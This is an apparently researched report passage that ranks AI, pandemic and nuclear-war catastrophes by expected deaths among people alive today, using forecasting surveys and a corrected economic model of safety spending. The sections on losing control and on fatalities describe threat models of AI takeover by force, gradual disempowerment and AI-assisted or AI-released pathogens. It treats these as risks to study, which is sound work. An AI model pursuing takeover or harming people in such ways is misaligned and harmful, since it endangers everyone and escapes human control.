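Jones values a one-percentage-point cut in the chance of death at $100,000 per person. His central budget costs about $134,000 per person over ten years, based on GDP of around $85,000 a head. That spending lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000. The person in the model therefore pays four times what the reduction is worth to them, and more than they should pay to remove the entire risk.

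The problem seems to be in how the model measures income. Spending and income cover the whole ten-year period, but the value of life is measured in single years of consumption. Willingness to pay is 60% of *one* year's GDP, but the formula treats it as 60% of GDP *every* year for ten years. This makes safety look ten times as valuable as it should. Neither of the economists whose comments on the paper we discuss below mentions the problem.

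With matching units, every score in the table falls to a tenth of its value. AI scores 0.42, engineered pandemics score 0.12, and even the last row reaches only 0.46. The order of the five cases stays the same, but the best budget for each is zero. Jones's simulations have the same mismatch in units, so their average budget is too high and the share of runs at zero is too low. We can't correct these results by dividing by ten, because the length of the risky period varies between runs.

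Large budgets can still make sense if the risk is larger. With a ten-year period and matching units, the 8.3% of GDP that Jones gives for a 0.5% risk is the right answer for a 5% risk, and 15.8% is right for a 10% risk. With his central values for how effective spending is, any spending is justified only if the initial risk is above about 2.4%. Someone who accepts the survey median of 5% could therefore still defend a huge budget for the sake of people alive today, but someone who accepts Jones's cautious 1% could not, unless safety work is more effective than he assumes.

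A simpler calculation in the same paper makes a better case for moderate spending. Jones supposes that raising the budget by 1% would lower the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level, for example from 1% to 0.9999%. For a person whose life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $10. The budget is about right when a 1% increase also costs $10, which implies $1,000 per person over the decade, or $100 a year. Jones gets 1.8% of GDP from these assumptions, but with matching units the figure is about 0.18%. For the United States, that is roughly $34 billion a year, still more than 300 times estimated world spending in 2024.

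### The comparison with COVID-19

Jones uses the pandemic to show that such large sums aren't absurd. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

In an earlier paper, *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020) estimated how much of one year's consumption people would give up to avoid all the deaths from the virus. They multiplied a death rate of 0.44% by the 14.5 years that a typical victim had left and by a value of six years' consumption for each year of life, which gives 38%. They lowered this to 28% because each further cut in consumption hurts more than the one before. With a death rate of 0.81%, from an early projection by Imperial College London, the adjusted figure was 41%. Jones's later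 paper describes the 28% as a share of GDP, but it is a share of consumption, which is smaller than GDP.

This calculation uses consistent units because the deaths and the sacrifice both fall within one year. The answer depends heavily on the victims' ages. If the same 0.44% of people died but had an average of 40 years left to live, it would be about 51% by our calculation. Preventing an AI catastrophe that killed people of all ages would therefore be worth more than preventing a disease like COVID-19 with the same number of deaths.

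But the 28% is the most that people would pay to avoid *every* death. Neither that figure nor the 4% shows how many lives another billion dollars would have saved.

### What economists said in reply

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, agreed that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger but questioned the benchmarks. Jones has to treat the loss of all human life as the sum of individual deaths, and Chevalier doubted that this reflects what societies are willing to pay. However, summing individual deaths is the right way to value extinction if only people alive today count.

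Chevalier then looked at US spending on another extinction risk, asteroids. The United States has spent roughly $3 billion on asteroid defence, and Chevalier guessed that this halved the risk. Those figures imply a value of about $0.75 million per American life, compared with $7.5 million in Jones's model. The calculation treats asteroids that could destroy only one city as if they would kill every American. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million, which is still very low. This is evidence about what governments do, and they may be spending too little on asteroids.

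Chevalier's point about who benefits is more useful for comparing causes. A government can give the vaccines it buys to its own citizens first, but research that prevents an AI catastrophe protects every country, so each has a reason to let others pay for it. Governments may therefore underfund AI safety more than pandemic preparation, which would leave more cheap opportunities in AI safety for anyone who counts lives worldwide.

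It is also unclear what the money would buy. Lashkari points out in a set of conference slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, so it is hard to separate spending on safety from a decision to build less AI. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known method is to slow AI progress dramatically, which he says won't happen because AI is too valuable. If Gans is right, the main cost of safety is the growth we give up, most of which a research budget doesn't include.

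Jones also assumes that more spending always lowers the risk. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, so more than a thousandfold) doubted this. People who work on AI safety often accuse each other of making things worse, and the commenter feared that spending $100 billion a year could leave the world in more danger than spending nothing. Similarly, pandemic research on dangerous viruses can cause the outbreaks it is meant to prevent.

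Other researchers are more hopeful about reducing the risk. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts expected pragmatic, cost-effective measures to lower the chance of catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI by 8 percentage points, to 9%. That is nearly half of the risk, about the share that Jones thought unlimited spending could remove. However, many catastrophic outcomes could fall far short of killing everyone.

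Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, measures spending on safety in computing power instead of money. In one scenario, an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research. The customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had over 18 months, and the chance of humans losing control of AI falls from 25% to 14%. The lost services would be worth very little compared with a year's GDP, but Gan built the scenario from people's judgments about risk, and nobody has measured how much a given amount of computing power improves safety.

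### The next million dollars

The biggest obstacle to ranking causes with this model is that Jones defines effectiveness as what spending a whole year's GDP would achieve, about $31 trillion for the United States. Current spending on AI safety is a tiny fraction of that. The model estimates the effect of amounts between the two with a smooth curve, on which the first dollar does only slightly more than the millionth or the billionth.

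On that curve, $10 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0001 percentage points, less than a tenth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI programme needs to pay for itself. With 8 billion people alive, the spending would prevent about 9,000 expected deaths, at $1.1 million each.

But suppose a few promising research projects need money now, and the first $10 billion would remove 1% of the danger. This is consistent with Jones's assumptions about spending a full year's GDP, because later spending could achieve correspondingly less. The same $10 billion would then prevent 800,000 expected deaths at $12,500 each, about ninety times as many. It is also uncertain how much the first spending on pandemic work would achieve, so a donor with a million dollars could accept all of Jones's central values and still not know which cause to choose.

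## How likely is each catastrophe, and how many living people would it kill?

Researchers have published dozens of probabilities for AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear wars, but often for quite different events. For example, one forecaster estimates the chance that a pandemic kills 80 million people by 2100, and another estimates the chance that AI destroys humanity's prospects by 2120. To count deaths among people alive today, we need a death toll for each event as well as its probability.

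Most forecasters use one of three thresholds. The first is a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. The second is extinction, which would kill all 8 billion. The third is an existential catastrophe, which has no minimum death toll because it can be a permanent loss of control. Few forecasters use Shulman and Thornley's threshold of 5 billion deaths, so anyone who wants a probability for that toll usually has to estimate it from forecasts that use the other thresholds.

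### A tournament covering all three risks

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about all three risks in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Eighty were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. The other 89 were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over a year or two. Between June and October they forecast alone, then joined teams, where they wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade each other.

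The organisers could not wait until 2100 to see who was right, so they used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored best. High scorers tended to give lower estimates of risk, according to Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute. But the superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts with one another, so the pattern may not mean that better forecasters see less danger.

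According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of people die within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 survive. Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute paid them to persuade each other.

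The pandemic figures are weaker than the others. The organisers worried that written arguments about deadly pathogens could help someone make one, so they asked about the worst pandemics only in separate surveys, without discussion. Seven biology experts answered the last of these, as Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

### AI

Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance of existential catastrophe if it arrives. Someone who accepts the 20% figure but is sure that human-level AI is coming this century should put the total risk at 20%.

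The largest surveys are of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 of them for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity within the next hundred years. The mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

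These opinions have been fairly stable. The journal version of the paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares the results with surveys from 2016 and 2022. The median chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in all three surveys, though the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The team ran another survey in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* still listed its results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

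The answers also varied with the wording. Asked about AI causing human extinction or severe disempowerment in any way, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. Asked only about this happening because humans lost control of AI, 51% did, although a narrower event can't be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap may be due to chance. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts on AI, not on forecasting.

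Researchers disagree partly because some know the arguments better than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero. The accompanying survey found that many AI experts have had little exposure to basic ideas in AI safety, so surveys of AI researchers may not reflect the views of people who have studied the danger. However, people who choose to study it are probably more worried to begin with.

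The newest forecasts come from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in May and June 2026. Its members estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within five years, the same threshold as in the tournament. They gave estimates for two scenarios, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*: a slow one in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

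If progress is slow, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If it is rapid, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute did not publish a combined figure for the two scenarios, but giving each a 50% chance would put the risk at about 6% by 2100.

Some people in the industry are much more worried. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The median panel expert gives AI at most half that chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2050, even if AI progresses rapidly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which might not involve any deaths. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that the average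 estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points of that.

Other alarming figures are based on much lower thresholds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. A million deaths, $100 billion of damage or a collapse of democratic norms would each count as catastrophic. In the 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050. We can infer little from either result about the chance of AI killing billions.

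### Losing control without mass death

Ord's estimate and the researcher surveys include futures in which AI takes power from humanity but leaves most people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this from extinction. People are spread across the world and some could adapt to a disaster, so anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction has to explain why nobody would survive. Permanent disempowerment could happen gradually, without any single disaster, as people hand over more decisions to AI and come to depend on it.

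Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives a rough guess that if AI took over by force, about half of everyone alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. An AI that didn't care about people at all would probably kill them as a side effect of expanding its industry. But protecting them might delay that expansion by less than a month, so even a slight preference for keeping people alive could be enough to save them. The notes give an 85% chance that an AI would have some such motive.

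Even if humanity survives an AI takeover, many people could die in it or in earlier failed attempts. The notes put the average death toll in those cases at about 35% of people. Combined with a 25% chance that everyone dies, this gives an expected toll of roughly 50%, or 4 billion people. The author calls the notes low-effort and very speculative. One reader thought an AI had at most a 10–15% chance of caring even slightly about humans, which would make the expected toll much higher.

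So if every catastrophe covered by Ord's 10% estimate were a takeover of this kind, the average toll would be about a fifth lower than the 5 billion that Shulman and Thornley assume. If many of them were gradual losses of control, the toll could be far lower. To a longtermist, permanent disempowerment may be almost as bad as extinction. Living people could also lose their freedom or their livelihoods, but a count of deaths doesn't include those harms.

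### Pandemics

Unlike AI disasters, large pandemics have a historical record. Many teams in the tournament started from how often a disease has killed more than 1% of humanity within five years, a threshold COVID-19 did not reach. Their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year. The most common estimates, 0.3% to 0.35%, imply a 20–24% chance of at least one such pandemic by 2100.

Most forecasters thought the true risk was lower. The median superforecaster gave 3.63% for natural pathogens, and the median biology expert gave 8.14%. They pointed to vaccines, antibiotics, disease surveillance and better general health. Some of the worst epidemics also struck people with no immunity to a disease that already existed elsewhere, as smallpox did in the Americas. That is less likely now that diseases travel so easily. But a new disease would spread faster today, and populations are older. The teams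 also disagreed about which centuries to count and how far to trust old death tolls.

Statistical models can estimate the likelihood of pandemics larger than any on record. A common choice is a power law, in which outbreaks become rarer by a constant factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. For example, the superforecasters gave a 3.63% chance of a natural pandemic killing over 1% of humanity and a 1% chance of one killing over 10%, so the larger one is 3.6 times rarer. Extending this pattern gives about a 0.36% chance of one killing over 5 billion people by 2100.

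For engineered pandemics, the same method gives about 0.2% from the superforecasters' numbers and 1.1% from the biology experts'. These figures are rough, partly because the questions about 1% and 10% came from different parts of the tournament. A power law must also stop applying at some point, since a pandemic can't kill more people than are alive. But if pandemics that kill ten times as many people are less than ten times rarer, the largest pandemics account for most of the expected deaths.

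Direct estimates for engineered pandemics vary widely. Shulman and Thornley report a 2008 survey at a conference on global catastrophes. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of an engineered pandemic killing at least a billion people by 2100 and a 2% chance of one causing extinction. They also combine two Metaculus forecasts, a 33% chance that the world's population falls by at least 10% within five years and a 23% chance that an engineered pathogen would be the cause of such a fall. Multiplying them gives 7.6%. In the tournament, the median biology expert gave a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 10% of humanity and a 1% chance of one causing extinction. The median superforecaster gave 0.8% and 0.01%.

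Much of the argument was about motive. Several forecasters thought making a dangerous pathogen would become easier than defending against one, while others questioned whether a government would want a weapon it can't aim.

The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile with each other. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks killing over 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, yet they gave a 3% chance of an engineered pandemic killing at least 800 million by 2100. Williams suggests that they may have answered the two questions without connecting them, or that they were thinking of other routes to a pandemic, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

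### Pandemics started with AI help

AI could also help people start epidemics. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing over 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. Most participants didn't expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

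GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone individuals. If AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills and helped them plan, the annual chance of an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1%. The report equates this increase with 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, which implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A pandemic that killed 10% of humanity would kill more than 500 times as many people. These studies give good reason to expect more epidemics, but much less evidence about how AI changes the chance of the largest ones.

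This report counts deaths from an AI-assisted biological attack under whichever field would prevent them, and counts each death only once. If an AI company prevents an attack by stopping its model from helping, the deaths avoided count towards AI safety. If a DNA supplier refuses a suspicious order, or a vaccine stops the outbreak, they count towards pandemic prevention. The same rule applies if an AI releases the pathogen itself.

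Both kinds of measure would often help. The institute's experts put the annual risk at 1.25% in a future where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. They thought it would fall to 0.4% if companies protected their models against misuse and DNA suppliers had to screen their customers and orders. Together, the measures would remove 0.85 percentage points. Suppose either would remove 0.6 points on its own. Crediting AI safety and pandemic prevention with 0.6 points each would give a total of 1.2, which is more than the measures would remove together. The measure introduced first should get 0.6 points and the other the remaining 0.25. If they start together, an even split is fairer.

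The forecasts don't follow this rule. A forecaster who expects AI to help cause a pandemic might include it under AI, under engineered pathogens, or under both, so it isn't safe to add the two probabilities.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons have existed for about 80 years, and nobody has yet fought a war in which both sides used them. Forecasters therefore rely on near misses, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, and on judgments about how leaders behave. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century at 5%. Shulman and Thornley say this is close to their own estimate of about 3% and roughly in line with other published estimates.

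However, some of the estimates they cite are much higher. Luisa Rodriguez combined expert and superforecaster judgments to get a 0.38% annual chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, or about 32% over a century at that rate. Martin Hellman estimated a 0.02% to 0.5% annual chance of a war arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, or 2% to 39% over a century. Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance of thermonuclear war before 2070, or about 0.25% a year.

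The estimates differ partly because they define nuclear war differently. Metaculus counts a war in which two countries each detonate at least 50 fairly powerful weapons outside their own territory, or three countries each detonate at least ten. Rodriguez's estimate covers any nuclear war between the two largest nuclear powers. Neither definition requires the use of most of the world's warheads, so combining a 32% chance of war with the death toll of an all-out war would be wrong.

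The death toll is even more uncertain than the probability. The explosions, fires and fallout of an all-out war might kill hundreds of millions of people. Soot from burning cities could also block sunlight for years if enough of it rose above the weather, where rain can't wash it out. In this nuclear winter, temperatures and rainfall would fall, most crops would fail, and people would starve even in countries far from the war. Rodriguez estimated that the famine following a war between the United States and Russia would kill 5.5 billion people on average. Xia and colleagues (2022) also support a toll of about 5 billion.

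Other researchers, including Reisner and colleagues (2018), doubt that the effects on the climate would be so severe. Researchers disagree about how much would burn and how high the soot would rise. The death toll also depends on how many warheads the two sides use and whether governments can ration food or find other sources of it. Compared with Rodriguez, Shulman thinks nuclear winter is less likely, the two sides would use fewer warheads, and emergency measures have a better chance of working. But he and Thornley still expect billions of deaths.

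The dispute over nuclear winter affects the probabilities too. The median superforecaster in the tournament gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. Without a severe famine, an all-out war that killed 400 million people would not reach that threshold. So someone who rejects nuclear winter should expect fewer wars to qualify as catastrophes, as well as fewer deaths in each war.

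### The estimates side by side

The death tolls are based on a world population of 8 billion. Where there are two tournament figures, the first is the superforecasters' median and the second is the experts' median.

| Risk | Source | Date | Period | Threshold | Probability | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Ord | 2020 | 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 10% | Few to 8 billion |
| AI | Researcher survey, Grace and colleagues | 2023 | 100 years | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% (median) | Few to 8 billion |
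| AI | Tournament, Hadshar | 2022 | To 2100 | Over 10% die in five years | 2.13%; 12% | Over 800 million |
| AI | Tournament, Hadshar | 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | 0.38%; 3% | 8 billion |
| AI | Metaculus, in *The Economics of p(doom)* | 2026 | To 2100 | Extinction or near-extinction | About 3% | Nearly 8 billion |
| AI | Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | 2026 | To 2100 | Over 10% die in five years | 2% if progress is slow; 10% if rapid | Over 800 million |
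| Natural pandemic | Tournament, Williams | 2022 | To 2100 | Over 1% die in five years | 3.63%; 8.14% | Over 80 million |
| Natural pandemic | Tournament, Williams | 2022 | To 2100 | Over 10% die in five years | 1%; 0.85% | Over 800 million |
| Engineered pandemic | Ord | 2020 | 100 years | Existential catastrophe | 3% | Few to 8 billion |
| Engineered pandemic | Tournament, Williams | 2022 | To 2100 | Over 1% die in five years | 4%; 10.25% | Over 80 million |
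| Engineered pandemic | Tournament, Williams | 2022 | To 2100 | Over 10% die in five years | 0.8%; 3% | Over 800 million |
| Engineered pandemic | Tournament, Williams | 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | 0.01%; 1% | 8 billion |
| Engineered pandemic | Metaculus, in Shulman and Thornley | 2025 | To 2100 | Population falls by at least 10% | 7.6% | At least 800 million |
| Human-caused epidemic | Expert study, Forecasting Research Institute | 2025 | The year 2028 | Over 100,000 deaths | 0.3%; 1.5% with capable AI | Over 100,000 |
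| Nuclear war | Ord | 2020 | 100 years | Full-scale war | 5% | Hundreds of millions to over 5 billion |
| Nuclear war | Rodriguez, in Shulman and Thornley | 2019 | One year | War between the US and Russia | 0.38% | 5.5 billion on average, from famine |
| Nuclear war | Metaculus, in Shulman and Thornley | 2025 | To 2070 | Thermonuclear war | 11% | No minimum |
| Nuclear war | Tournament, Hadshar | 2022 | To 2100 | Over 10% die in five years | 4% (superforecasters) | Over 800 million |
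| Nuclear war | Tournament, Hadshar | 2022 | To 2100 | Extinction | 0.074% (superforecasters) | 8 billion |

The superforecasters rank the risks differently for catastrophe and for extinction. They put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity at 4% for nuclear war, 2.13% for AI, and 1.8% for natural and engineered pandemics combined. But they consider AI by far the most likely of the three to cause extinction. Dividing their median forecasts for extinction by those for catastrophe suggests that about 18% of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones and less than 1% of pandemics.

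The experts ranked AI highest on both measures. They gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with just under 4% for pandemics. The two groups' estimates were closest for nuclear war, so the experts' figure for nuclear war was probably also well below 12%.

Ord and the superforecasters agree that AI is the most likely cause of the worst outcomes, but they disagree about what comes second. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is 30 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters think nuclear war is about seven times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause extinction. Existential catastrophe is a broader category than extinction, but that can't easily explain a reversal this large.

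These probabilities aren't enough to rank the catastrophes by expected deaths, which also depend on how far the toll would exceed each threshold. They also aren't enough to show where money would do the most good. When the organisers asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, both groups gave AI the largest share, even though the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe.

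### Experts or superforecasters?

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants with better short-term records were no more or less worried about the long-term risks. Most individuals would have done better by assuming that nothing would change. So we can't use these results to decide which group to trust about 2100.

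Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

By their own reasoning, the superforecasters should become more worried if AI progresses faster. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100 if human-level AI arrived by 2070, compared with 0.225% without that condition. The experts' figure rose from 2% to 6%, so most of the disagreement remains even if both sides expect human-level AI. The superforecasters doubted that an AI could reach people in remote places, or would try to, and they expected humans to defend themselves.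 Others replied that an AI might have many ways to attack and need only one to succeed.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to see whether longer discussion would help. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

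Both groups' forecasts warrant caution. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, so the experts probably included more people who were already worried about AI. The superforecasters earned their record on questions about the next year or two, where predicting no dramatic change is often correct.

Very small probabilities are also hard to put into numbers. In a related survey of college graduates, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. The tournament's participants were more used to thinking about probability, but nobody has checked how much the format affected them. Any effect would matter especially for the extinction estimates, many of which are far below 1%.

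The superforecasters' ranking of nuclear war above AI is not very secure, because they made their forecasts in 2022, before much of the AI progress that surprised them. If they doubled their 2.13% for an AI catastrophe and left nuclear war at 4%, AI would come first. Their estimate of extinction more than quadrupled when they assumed human-level AI by 2070, so a doubling would not be a large change.

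## What happens to the ranking when deaths short of extinction count in full?

Alexandrie and Eden start by comparing no catastrophe, one that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. The comparison comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where the catastrophes are nuclear wars. Parfit expected most people to think that the greater loss is between peace and a war that kills 99%, but he thought the loss between that war and one that kills everyone was "very much greater".

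The argument depends on how long the future could be. Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. Parfit expected classical utilitarians to agree because they would mourn the happiness that future people would have had. He also expected agreement from people who care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, because they would mourn the achievements that humanity had not yet reached.

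If we count only people now alive, the first step is 99 times as bad as the second. If we also count later generations, the loss from extinction is 8 billion deaths plus F, where F is the value of the lost future measured in deaths. The loss from the second step is then 80 million plus F, compared with 7.92 billion from the first. The second step is worse if F exceeds 7.84 billion, roughly one future generation the size of today's population. This assumes that the survivors of the first war eventually rebuild.

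Most people answer as if F were small. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed British participants using a version of Parfit's question with 80% killed instead of 99%, and 23% judged extinction uniquely bad. In an American sample, 19% did. When the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them, the British figure rose to 47%, which suggests that the immediate deaths had been drawing people's attention away from the future. The American figure changed less, and that change could have been due to chance. People devoted to reducing existential risk consistently judged extinction uniquely bad.

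The public may not rank dangers by expected deaths. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (2026), Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. A 5% chance of 8 billion deaths amounts to 400 million expected deaths, but participants ranked preventing extinction sixth of eight goals, just behind improving law and order.

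### From a very large F to zero

Counting only people alive today sets F to zero. The example below shows how this changes the ranking of the three causes by scale. It is only an illustration. It covers one century, uses estimates from Ord and the 2008 conference survey, and ignores when each catastrophe would happen.

- AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction.
- Pandemics have a 3% chance of causing extinction, and a separate 10% chance of killing a billion people.
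- Full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening and would kill 5 billion people. That 5% includes a 0.1% chance of a war that causes an existential catastrophe, which we count as extinction.

| Value of F | Expected loss from AI | Expected loss from pandemics | Expected loss from nuclear war | AI compared with pandemics | AI compared with nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 800 million | 340 million | 253 million | 2.4 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 |
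| 8 billion | 1.6 billion | 580 million | 261 million | 2.8 to 1 | 6.1 to 1 |
| 80 billion | 8.8 billion | 2.7 billion | 333 million | 3.2 to 1 | 26 to 1 |
| Very large | 10% of F | 3% of F | 0.1% of F | 3.3 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

AI comes first in every row. Leaving out future people barely changes its lead over pandemics, but cuts its lead over nuclear war by a factor of about thirty. Deaths in catastrophes that humanity survives make up 97% of the expected deaths from nuclear war and 29% of those from pandemics. They make up none of the AI total, because the example includes no AI disasters short of extinction.

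The ratio of 100 to 1 probably exaggerates the difference even for a longtermist. Shulman and Thornley point out that humanity could survive a nuclear war but be left more vulnerable to other existential catastrophes. If a full-scale war raised that later risk by ten percentage points, the ratio would fall to about 17 to 1.

### How low would the AI risk have to be?

With F at zero, AI ranks below pandemics if its chance of causing extinction is below 4.25%, and below nuclear war if that chance is below about 3.2%. With a very large F, those thresholds are 3% and 0.1%. The next table lowers the AI figure and keeps the pandemic and nuclear figures fixed.

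| Chance of extinction from AI | Expected deaths from AI | AI's rank with F at zero | AI's rank with a very large F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | First | First |
| 5% | 400 million | First | First |
| 4% | 320 million | Second | First |
| 3% | 240 million | Third | Tied for first |
| 1% | 80 million | Third | Second |
| 0.03% | 2.4 million | Third | Third |

A reader who accepts the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers would still put AI first, but only narrowly. At the 3% that the tournament's experts gave for extinction, AI is roughly level with nuclear war. The 4% and 0.03% come from Freitas-Groff (2023), who estimated the chance of AI causing extinction by 2070 from categories of comparable events, called reference classes. Different ways of combining the categories gave averages between those two figures. The estimates would be somewhat higher over a full century.

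The table is a little unfair to AI, because it pairs sceptical forecasts for AI with Ord's high estimate for pandemics. The tournament's superforecasters were sceptical about both. Using only their forecasts, and assuming that every catastrophe short of extinction kills 800 million people, the least that would qualify, we get about 44 million expected deaths from AI, 37 million from nuclear war and 15 million from pandemics. But if those catastrophes kill 2 billion people on average, the totals are 65 million for AI, 84 million for nuclear war and 37 million for pandemics. Nuclear war comes first at any average above about 1.1 billion. (This is approximate, because it subtracts the median forecast for extinction from the median for all catastrophes.)

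With the tournament experts' forecasts, AI leads pandemics by about 3 to 1 whether the smaller catastrophes kill 800 million people or several billion. People who think AI is fairly likely to cause extinction can therefore ignore most of the uncertainty about smaller catastrophes. For people who think extinction is very unlikely, the ranking depends mainly on how many would die in a nuclear famine.

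AI's total also depends on how many people a takeover would kill. The example treats every AI catastrophe as extinction. If Redwood Research's rough guess of half of humanity applied to the whole 10% risk, AI's total would be 400 million, and it would still come first, but not by much. If, in addition, half of that risk came from a gradual loss of control that killed nobody, the total would be 200 million and AI would come third. Freitas-Groff's work suggests that the distinction between losing control and dying matters a lot, since the average estimates of the share of humanity's resources AI would control were 16% to 26%, far above the estimates for extinction.

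Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees with Redwood Research and expects an AI takeover to cause either relatively few deaths or extinction. Levin thinks people would fight back, so an AI is unlikely to kill them just as a side effect of building factories. The estimates in the post put average deaths in a takeover at about 89% of humanity, which would bring expected deaths from AI to 712 million. On that view, treating takeover as extinction, as the original example does, is roughly right.

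### Work that saves people in smaller disasters

A vaccine platform or a stockpile of masks can save lives both in an ordinary outbreak and in one that threatens everyone. Suppose a set of such measures makes every kind of pandemic in the example 10% less likely. The measures would prevent 24 million expected deaths from extinction and 10 million from pandemics that kill a billion people. If we add one COVID-sized pandemic per century, with a toll of 24 million, they would prevent another 2.4 million, for a total of 36.4 million. About a third of the deaths prevented would be from pandemics that humanity survives.

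Even if the measures didn't work against the very worst pathogens, they would still prevent 12.4 million expected deaths, as many as cutting the risk of extinction from AI from 10% to about 9.85%. With a very large F, their value would be close to zero. The United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019, and Shulman and Thornley note that much of this kind of spending is poorly suited to the most extreme threats. A longtermist might want to redirect it, but someone who counts only people alive today has less reason to.

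Disease surveillance has the same advantage, since a network that monitors for engineered pathogens can also detect a new flu. Baum (2015), in *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, calls such gains co-benefits and gives wider public health as the example for pandemics. Baum argues that near-term safety and co-benefits are enough to justify most actions that reduce catastrophic risk, even for people who don't care about the far future.

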